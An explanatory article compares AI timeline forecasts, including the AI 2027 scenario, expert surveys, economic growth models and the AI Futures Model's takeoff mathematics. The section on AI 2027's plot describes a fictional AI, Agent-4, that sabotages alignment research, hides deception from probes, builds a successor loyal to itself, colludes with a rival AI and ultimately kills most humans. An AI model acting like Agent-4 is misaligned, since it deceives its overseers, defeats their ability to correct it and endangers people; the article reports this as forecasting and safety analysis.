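# Timelines to superhuman AI: scenario forecasts, expert surveys and economic models compared

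## What is being forecast, and by which methods

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing the work of a research scientist or of every human worker. The three main forecasting methods are dated scenarios backed by simulation models, surveys of AI researchers or panels of experienced forecasters, and economic models of growth.

Forecasts current at the end of 2026 differ widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff, in 2027. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, expects artificial general intelligence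 (AGI) in 2050. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, proven forecasters and the general public, and the median forecast in every group was that US gross domestic product (GDP) would grow about 2.5% a year up to 2030, close to the recent rate.

These forecasts are about different things. The 2027 date is for a change in the research staff of one company, and it could come true without anything changing outside that company. The 2050 date is for a commercial product that beats strong professionals in every desk job. The 2.5% figure is for the output of a whole country, which AI affects only when firms buy it and reorganize their work around it. Karger and colleagues therefore describe economic forecasts about AI as joint forecasts of what the systems can do and how fast they spread.

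Someone could accept all three forecasts only by believing that the step from automated AI research to general ability takes about two decades. Most of the people behind the 2027 date don't believe this. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The median expert on the panel, answering half a year earlier, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. The spread therefore comes partly from wording and partly from real disagreement.

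### The milestones

People define AGI so differently that the term causes a good deal of confusion. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, largely dropped it in the *AI Futures Model* (2025) and defined a series of narrower milestones instead. The lowest is the Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, group members Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather give up its human software engineers than its use of AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher adds what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Forecasters call the period between that milestone and AI far beyond humans the takeoff.

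Surveys of AI researchers use two other milestones. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some about machines that can do every task ("high-level machine intelligence") and others about machines that can do every occupation ("full automation of labor"). The table compares these milestones with the panel's AGI and with explosive growth, the economists' nearest equivalent.

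| Milestone | Who uses it | What must be true | Does cost count? | Does adoption count? | What the forecast assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Yes: the AI may use 5% of the company's computing power | No | No deliberate slowdown |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Yes: 1% of computing power for research taste, 5% for coding | No | No deliberate slowdown |
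| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI Futures Project | AI matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work; the test is automating 95% of US remote jobs | Loosely: any tenth of those jobs must fit on half of US computing power for AI | No | No deliberate slowdown |
| Superintelligence | AI Futures Project | AI stands twice as far above the best humans as they stand above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Loosely: a large technology company's resources must suffice | No | No deliberate slowdown |
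| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | A system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most panelists agree that it does | Yes: at most five times the cost of human labor | No, but the system must be on sale | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Grace and colleagues | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes: machines must be cheaper | No | Science continues without major disruption |
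| Full automation of labor | Grace and colleagues | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes: machines must be cheaper | No | Nothing stated |
| Explosive growth | Economists | The economy grows about ten times faster than today, often meaning 15% to 30% a year or more | Only through its effect on output | Yes | Varies with the model |

Small differences in these tests can change a forecast date a lot. An AI lawyer that outperforms nearly all human lawyers but costs three times as much per case would meet the panel's cost limit for AGI but fail the researchers' test for high-level machine intelligence. Whether a test includes physical work also matters. If software were excellent but robots were clumsy, Top-Expert-Dominating AI could exist while surgeons and electricians kept their jobs and labor was far from fully automatable. A milestone that covers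 every occupation cannot be reached until AI can do the one that is hardest to automate.

Even nearly identical questions can produce very different forecasts. Grace and colleagues told respondents in both cases to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, and a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (every task) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (every job) only by 2116. Anyone who cites "the researchers' date" for human-level AI is therefore choosing between two answers 69 years apart.

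### Most likely year and median year

Forecasts of arrival dates are usually lopsided. AI cannot arrive earlier than now, but it could arrive very late, so the probabilities bunch up in the near years and trail off through the rest of the century. In such a distribution the most likely single year (the mode) comes well before the year by which the chance reaches 50% (the median). Here is an invented forecaster:

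| Year | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2080 | 47%, in equal yearly shares | 100% |

The same forecast has a mode of 2027, a median of 2030 and a mean of about 2041. The forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year while thinking AI is four times as likely to arrive in some other year.

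Confusion between the most likely year and the median has already led to misreporting. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in the year they thought most likely, but their medians were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. When the group published new figures some months later, several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared the old mode with a newer number based on medians, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was the end of 2030. Measured from 2027, his forecast seems to have slipped by nearly four years, but his median had moved by about two and a half.

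In a survey, "median" often also means the middle person in a group. The panel's 2050 is a median in both senses, because each expert named a year by which the chance reaches 50%, and 2050 is the middle one of those years. Members of a group can disagree wildly even when their median looks settled.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast accounts for every way the world might go. A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first, and people often leave out that condition when they repeat the forecast.

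The panel's 2050 is a case in point. Panelists first gave the chance that AGI, by the panel's test, comes before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. They then gave a year on the supposition that it does come: 2050 at the median, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Putting the "if" back in means multiplying by 0.8. The chance of AGI by 2050 drops from 50% to 40%, the chance by 2039 from 25% to 20%, and the point at which AGI becomes more likely than not moves to somewhere around 2057. (This is rough arithmetic, because medians across different people do not multiply exactly.)

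The 2027 date depends on a different condition, that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, three months earlier, likewise gave dates for development at the fastest technically feasible pace. Lifland and colleagues also argue for a pause. If governments or companies did pause, 2027 could pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong because its condition had not been met.

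Economists tend to express their conditions as scenarios. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, describe three for the years to 2030. These range from the mildest, in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth, to the most extreme, in which growth rises to 15% a year. This is not a forecast range, because a scenario becomes part of a forecast only when someone assigns it a probability. The economists in the Karger study did so when they gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average chance of 14%.

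### Growth rates as doubling times

Because growth compounds, yearly percentages are easier to judge when converted to doubling times. An economy growing at a yearly rate g, written as a decimal, doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives a good approximation.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 times today's |
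| 4% | 18 years | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 11 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 times |

An economy growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, while one growing 30% a year doubles about four times in a decade. No country has ever sustained growth that fast, so economists treat explosive growth as a different kind of claim from an optimistic growth forecast.

Small differences in annual growth also add up to large differences in the size of the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) compares US growth of 2.5% a year with 3.5%. By 2050 the economy would be $43.7 trillion at the lower rate and $54.7 trillion at the higher one, a quarter larger. For the same reason, a forecast of half a point of extra growth is a bigger claim than it sounds, because going from 2.0% to 2.5% cuts the doubling time from 35 years to 28.

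The 2030 figure in the Karger study is an annualized rate over the five years 2025 to 2029, so it can hide a late jump. If growth ran at 2% for four of those years and then jumped to 10% in the last, the five-year figure would be about 3.6%. That is similar to growth in a good spell of the 1990s, even though the final year would break with all of modern US history.

### Where the three methods came from

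The scenario method, in the form that led to *AI 2027*, started at a workshop. Kokotajlo announced it in June 2021 in *Vignettes workshop*, a post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts. He proposed that people write plausible future histories of the world and then criticize the implausible parts of one another's. For his own, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), he wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on up to 2026. This procedure forces a writer to be specific and to make each year follow from the last. It also makes the whole story much less probable than any of its steps. If each of five steps has a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance that all five come true is only 17%. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year later. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, *AI 2027*.

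*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first of these surveys, which went out in 2016 to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 replied. The survey asked about both high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor, and respondents already expected full automation much later. Repeat surveys in 2022 and 2023 kept the questions nearly unchanged, so answers from different years can be compared. Panels such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, question the same people every month. They include superforecasters, who are people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

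Growth accounting is much older than either and was not developed to study AI. Robert Solow gave it its standard form in 1957. An economist takes the growth of output, subtracts the part that more capital and labor can explain, and calls the rest total factor productivity, the usual measure of technical progress. Later economists divided production into tasks, which lets them estimate how productivity changes when machines take over some of them. These estimates depend on outside assumptions about how many tasks AI will take over and how much it will save on each, so economists who use the same equations can still get very different growth rates.

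## AI 2027: a dated story with two endings

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published on April 3, 2025, follows AI from the unreliable assistants of 2025 to systems that surpass every human AI researcher by September 2027. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. Both reach superintelligence within about six months and continue to 2030 and beyond. Supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security explain the reasoning. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers missed these supplements, which he thinks turn a "cool story" into a contribution backed by research.

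### How the authors wrote it

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, he recalls in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. The team wrote one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in *What 2026 looks like*. They started with mid-2025 and continued until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They extrapolated trends for the early years. For the politics, they ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. They also collected comments from more than 100 people.

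The AI 2027 team argues that writing in so much detail exposes gaps that vague claims hide. Almost any future fits the claim that AI might take over, but a writer who has to decide which company, which month and who votes will notice when a step doesn't work. For example, Lifland says the team tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which the world slows down for long enough to be safe even if making AI trustworthy takes years, but they couldn't find one with international politics they believed in.

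The supplements shaped the story less than readers might assume. The computing forecast came early and went almost directly into the text. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the plot to 2028 or doubling the length of the takeoff would have required extensive rewriting, so the team made few changes. Lifland says these two forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning, although the takeoff forecast did affect the spacing of the milestones. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the work, but the team did not change the story's date.

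### From coding agents to superintelligence

The leading company in the story is a fictional American firm, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a meal or total up a spreadsheet, though they often make mistakes. Coding agents already save programmers hours. OpenBrain builds the largest data centers in the world and designs its models to help with AI research.

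AI 2027 uses a progress multiplier to compare how fast a company improves its algorithms with and without AI help. In early 2026 of the scenario, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 gives a multiplier of 1.5, so one week of work achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier covers only algorithms. AI 2027 estimates that these account for about half of AI progress and extra computing power for the rest.

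From here, each model speeds up the development of the next. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027. By March, OpenBrain has automated coding with Agent-3, and its human researchers mostly help by judging which experiments are worth running. In September, Agent-4 is better than any human at that too.

In the scenario, China's leadership starts pooling the country's AI research and chips around DeepCent in mid-2026. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. By the autumn DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, so the United States could lose its lead if OpenBrain pauses to check for danger.

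Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. AI 2027 traces this to training. OpenBrain rewards Agent-4 mostly for succeeding at hard tasks and can check its honesty only in a fairly narrow area. Outside that area, a claim that merely looks honest earns the same reward as an honest one. Agent-4 ends up driven to succeed and to advance research, and it treats the company's rules roughly as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulation. It holds back alignment research that might expose it and plans to build a successor loyal to itself.

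OpenBrain begins to suspect Agent-4 because of an odd test result. When an older model adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover, but these probes are known to give false alarms, so the company has good reason for suspicion but no proof. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote that they find it very plausible that such scheming would go unnoticed.

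### The takeoff multipliers

In the faster of its two endings, the story goes from automated coding to superintelligence in nine months. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains how that could happen. It first estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, with no AI help and no increase in training compute. It then shortens these estimates using the multiplier, which rises along the way.

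AI 2027's first milestone, the superhuman coder, is more demanding than the Automated Coder in the group's later model. A company reaches it when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best human coder. The superhuman AI researcher must meet the same requirements for number and speed in all of AI research.

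| Milestone | Date in the story | Median date in the supplement (80% interval) | Progress multiplier | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years |
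| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | – |

The multiplier of 5 already allows for bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster. Research as a whole speeds up far less, because people still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and choose the next experiments.

The first gap represents four years of human research, which would take almost ten months at a multiplier of 5 and about two months at 25. If the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 at a steady percentage rate, the gap takes a little under five months. AI 2027's simulation, which includes the chance that there is no gap, gives a median of 0.3 years. Four forecasts that FutureSearch collected gave a longer median of 0.55 years.

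The three gaps add up to about 118 years of human research, which the story fits into nine months. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the same work would take about 24 years. The fast takeoff therefore depends on multipliers that no one has observed. To estimate the multiplier of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied most on a survey that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. Their 80% interval for how long humans alone would take to close the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which they consider unavoidable because there is so little evidence.

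### One vote, two endings

In October 2027 someone leaks OpenBrain's internal warning about Agent-4 to the New York Times. The White House and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee, and worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is close behind. The committee votes 6–4, and the reader chooses whether the majority votes to stop using Agent-4 or to continue.

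In the race ending, the committee votes to carry on. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and by the end of 2027 officials in Washington depend on Agent-5's advice. Robot factories spread through special economic zones in 2028 and are producing a million robots a month by year's end. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a peace treaty that is really a bargain between the two of them, under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. In mid-2030 the successor finds people in the way of its expansion and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

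In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers then question isolated copies, which contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read. This makes it less capable, with a multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70, but researchers would be able to see any plotting. To protect the American lead, the President makes the trailing US companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. Later models in the series are aligned, but China's AI is not, and it secretly betrays its government. Humanity survives and grows rich, while a small group of executives and officials controls the AIs.

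Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 in the slowdown ending and in December 2027 in the other, so the slowdown delays it by only about four months. The vote alone does not save people, because researchers must also solve alignment in those months. Lifland told AXRP that people in the slowdown ending could not have been very confident that things would go well. He also agreed with the host, Daniel Filan, that this ending is mostly a forecast of what governments would do and is somewhat wishful about alignment.

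Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which they found the most plausible course of events. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show what would most likely have to happen, from the same starting point, for humans to stay in control. In a note at the branch point, they say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They think slowing down is a better choice than racing, but they reject many of the other decisions in both branches. Lifland says they also included two endings because, with only one, readers might have thought the team was more certain of it than they were.

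### What the authors claimed

AI 2027 is set in the year its authors considered most likely, which was earlier than their median forecasts. Through the end of 2026, the story relies heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The authors warned that it is less reliable after that, when AI's effect on AI research dominates. They thought the progress described for 2027 could go up to five times slower or faster. The AI Futures Project's next model, in December 2025, put full coding automation about three to five years later than its first model did.

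AI 2027 deliberately keeps some of its assumptions modest. It says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Other details are guesses, included because a story has to be specific. Lifland recalls putting the chance that the AIs would have the particular goals described in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

### The problem of improbable detail

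A long story can be convincing and very unlikely at the same time. Each added detail makes the whole less probable but easier to picture, and people tend to judge what they can picture as more likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Here is how it could affect a reader of *AI 2027*, with invented probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Chance of everything so far |
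|---|---|---|
| A superhuman coder exists by the end of 2027 | 30% | 30% |
| Superintelligence follows within about a year | 50% | 15% |
| The AI is misaligned | 50% | 7.5% |
| China steals a model and stays close behind | 40% | 3% |
| The company finds suggestive evidence but no proof | 40% | 1.2% |
| The committee votes to continue | 60% | 0.7% |

None of these steps looks far-fetched, but together they have less than one chance in a hundred.

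The low total can also lead readers to underestimate the risk. Misaligned superintelligence by about 2028 requires only the first three steps, and their joint probability is 7.5%, about ten times that of the full plot. The story would end just as badly if OpenBrain never noticed anything wrong, or if China were years behind and OpenBrain continued anyway. To undermine the warning, a critic has to challenge the steps it depends on, which are the fast takeoff and the misalignment.

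Lifland replies that any specific account of the future is unlikely, including the one that comes true. On this view, a scenario is one path drawn from a wide range of possible paths. He also explains that the team did not simply choose the most likely event at every point because the resulting story would be too calm. If each month has a 3% chance of some wild event, the best guess for any single month is that nothing wild happens, but the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 63%. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* has too few surprises, though he concedes that adding more would have given critics more to mock.

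A dated story also lets people check each step separately, even after the story as a whole has proved wrong. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* to be roughly on track but notes that China did not centralize its AI companies by mid-2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. This would not have contradicted a forecast that predicted only tension between the United States and China.

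These replies are good reasons to write scenarios but weaker reasons to rely on a single one, because you can't tell from one scenario how widely the other possible paths vary. The authors chose what they thought most likely on the big questions and filled in the rest, so *AI 2027* is also not a true random draw. Lifland says they never worked out in detail what they were optimizing for. The vividness was intentional, and he counts it as an advantage that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument, but he was surprised by how many readers fixed on the year in the title.

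One way to avoid this problem is to offer several scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, systematically varies the main uncertainties to produce five, including some in which AI capabilities level off. Someone who reads all five is less likely to mistake one for a prophecy, though such a wide set is also harder to prove wrong.

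### Before and after: *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2040*

In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, extended trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He expected automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. *AI 2027* shares much of this reasoning about takeoff, but it tells a story with characters and monthly events, while Aschenbrenner writes an argument. He also draws a different political lesson. He wants the United States to keep a firm lead over China, whereas in *AI 2027* the committee keeps using a dangerous system because it fears losing that lead.

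In July 2026 the team, AI Futures Project, published its own policy proposal, *AI 2040*, which is subtitled *Plan A* and is explicitly a recommendation. In this scenario superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, write that the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions and spend the extra decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of both scenarios, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one year.

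*AI 2040* reverses the assumptions of the slowdown ending. In 2025 the authors tried to predict how governments would behave and hoped that alignment would be easy. Now they describe how governments should behave and try to be realistic about how long alignment takes. The year 2040 is therefore part of a proposal and does not mean that they have moved their forecast from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls *AI 2040* a wish list.

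### How readers received the story

*AI 2027* reached far more people than forecasting reports usually do. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended it for helping people notice important questions, while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. That is a more limited endorsement than agreeing with its dates. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* called it the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise, and examined what would have to be true for such a short timeline.

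The best-known criticism, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, mainly targeted the timelines model. Lifland says it led the team to correct some errors, but he rejects titotal's broader argument that this kind of exercise has little value.

Nardo objects that Kokotajlo built his reputation on technical predictions, while his political and cultural ones have mostly been less accurate. In *What 2026 looks like*, he foresaw chatbots that write out their reasoning, but he also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. Nardo thinks politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that extending a trend line cannot show how the public will react to a warning or whether Washington and Beijing will negotiate. If that is right, *AI 2027* is least reliable at its branch point, where the outcome depends on a leak, a public backlash and a vote by ten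 people.

The *AI 2027* team hoped critics would respond with their own scenarios, and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones. Lifland told AXRP that the scenarios people sent in were less exciting than the team had hoped, and that he was disappointed by how little good work had built on *AI 2027*.

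## The model behind the scenario and how its dates have moved

*AI 2027* came with separate models for timelines and takeoff. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced them with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model, which runs from today's AI through an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence. The group warns that only some of the model's numbers are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. Its forecast dates moved a year or more later with the new model and have since moved about two years earlier, partly because the group changed the equations and partly because of new evidence.

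### From computing power to automated coding

The model measures AI progress on a single scale called effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by software efficiency (the gain from better algorithms). If a company triples its training computation and finds algorithms that need half as much computation for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. The model takes the company's supply of computing power and the size of its human staff as outside inputs. The group allows for slower growth in both in future, as companies run into limits on chip production, energy, investment and hiring.

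The original version estimated how far today's AI is from an Automated Coder using time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of coding task it completes 80% of the time, expressed in hours of skilled human work. The authors guessed what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, extended the trend to that length, and found the effective compute at that point.

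On the way there, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks, and humans do the rest. The tasks barely substitute for one another, so extra finished tests do little to make up for missing training code. If they could not substitute at all, automating a share f of the work would speed it up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The model allows slight substitution, but most of the speedup still comes when nearly all the work is automated.

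Research as a whole gains much less than coding does. A hundred times as much coding labor helps about as much as having the same coders work ten times faster, because people (or AIs) who work in parallel have to coordinate and wait for one another. The company also has a limited number of chips for experiments, so once it has plenty of coders, more of them add little.

### Research taste and the feedback loop

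Automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but someone still has to choose which ones to run. The model's second stage covers skill at making these choices, called research taste. The model's original estimate was that a researcher in the top tenth of a percent gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. As effective compute grows, AI moves up the same scale. At first it is better than only the weakest researchers, so it changes little. Once it passes the best ones, the whole company can use its choices, which improve with each new AI model.

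The third stage starts when AI has replaced all the human researchers. Better taste raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, which improves taste again. Whether this loop speeds up or runs down depends on how fast good ideas get harder to find. The model uses a standard equation from the economics of research:

growth rate of S = R / S^β

Here S is software efficiency, R is research effort and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. With constant effort, growth slows as S rises. But if computing power stays fixed and taste improves with software efficiency, so that R grows in proportion to S^m, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β). If m is larger than β, progress accelerates even without new chips. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

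With the group's median values in December 2025, m was 0.248 and β was 0.315, so the loop slowed, with each doubling of research speed taking about 1.2 times as long as the one before. In the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, the ratio was about 0.7. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take 22 months at a ratio of 1.2 and eight months at 0.7. At 0.7, even an endless series of doublings would fit into ten months, though physical limits would end it first.

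Runs of the simulation varied widely around the median. Doublings got faster in 38% of them, and 17% were at least as explosive as the old takeoff model. Superintelligence is still possible if doublings slow down, because the company keeps adding chips. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. His simulation had given 26% and 43%. He raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out what AI could do for chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

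### Measured numbers and guesses

| Number | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | METR's measurements, plus judgment about which recent models to weigh most | 5.5 months in December 2025; 4 to 4.5 months in April 2026 |
| 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs | Judgment | Kokotajlo: 3 years of human work, later 1 year |
| Whether each doubling comes faster than the last | Judgment | Median estimate: somewhat faster |
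| Growth in computing power and staff | Past trends, plus judgment about when they slow | Varies by year |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | Judgment, guided by how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other skills | Among the most important numbers for takeoff |
| How much faster research would go with unlimited coders but no extra chips | Judgment | 90% interval from 2 to about 200 times |

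Each number in the model has a range instead of a single value. A Monte Carlo simulation picks one value from every range, calculates when each milestone arrives, and repeats this many times with new picks. The model's probability of an Automated Coder by 2030 is the share of runs in which one exists by then. Some picks are correlated: in a run where AI learns to code quickly, it tends to acquire research taste quickly too, so early dates usually come with fast takeoffs.

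In its list of past predictions, the AI Futures Project separates model outputs from each author's own "all-things-considered" forecast, which adjusts for what the model leaves out. In December 2025, Lifland's simulation gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085.

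The guess that each doubling of the time horizon will take less time than the last can affect the model's dates more than everything else in it. The argument for it is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If the first doubling takes five months and each one after it takes 10% less time, the horizon reaches infinity in 50 months, whereas it never does if every doubling takes five months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that this assumption alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

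The METR note presents a simpler model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. It doesn't use time horizons or model research taste separately, and it assumes AI never automates quite all of the work. It still gives a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development. That date moves past 2036 only if several pessimistic assumptions hold together, for example that AI needs more than 37 times as much effective compute to go from automating half the work to automating 73% of it, and that ideas also get harder to find unusually fast. So the claim that AI research is heading for near-total automation in the 2030s doesn't depend on the most doubtful guess in the larger model, though a date in the 2020s depends on it much more.

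### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

By August 2026 the forecasters had lost some confidence in time horizons as well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The update kept the time-horizon method but added two others. All three estimate the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding.

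Company revenue is the least direct of them. Revenue at the leading AI company had grown about tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and the best models were gaining about 15 points a year. The authors extend that relationship to guess a company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder. They expect revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how many chips a company sets aside for customers, which are weak evidence of whether AI can write training code.

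The authors put most weight on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An engineer with an uplift of 2 does two days' work in one. The uplift that an Automated Coder would imply is much clearer than the time horizon it would imply, but uplift is harder to measure.

In its simplest form the method needs three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help at all, so the quantity to extend is the gain, uplift minus 1. If the gain doubles every d months, then:

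months to go = d × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table changes one of his estimates at a time.

| Uplift today | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Months to go | Automated Coder |
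|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 34 | June 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |

The uplift an Automated Coder would provide is the least certain number, but it affects the forecast date least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months. The doubling time, which Kokotajlo sets at 5 months, affects the date most. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, average reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain, which is uplift minus 1, rose from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. But the newest model in that period, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, and correcting for this lengthens the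 doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 out of respect for colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Exaggerating the gain by a constant factor wouldn't change the estimated doubling time, but if they have exaggerated more as the models improved, the estimate is too short.

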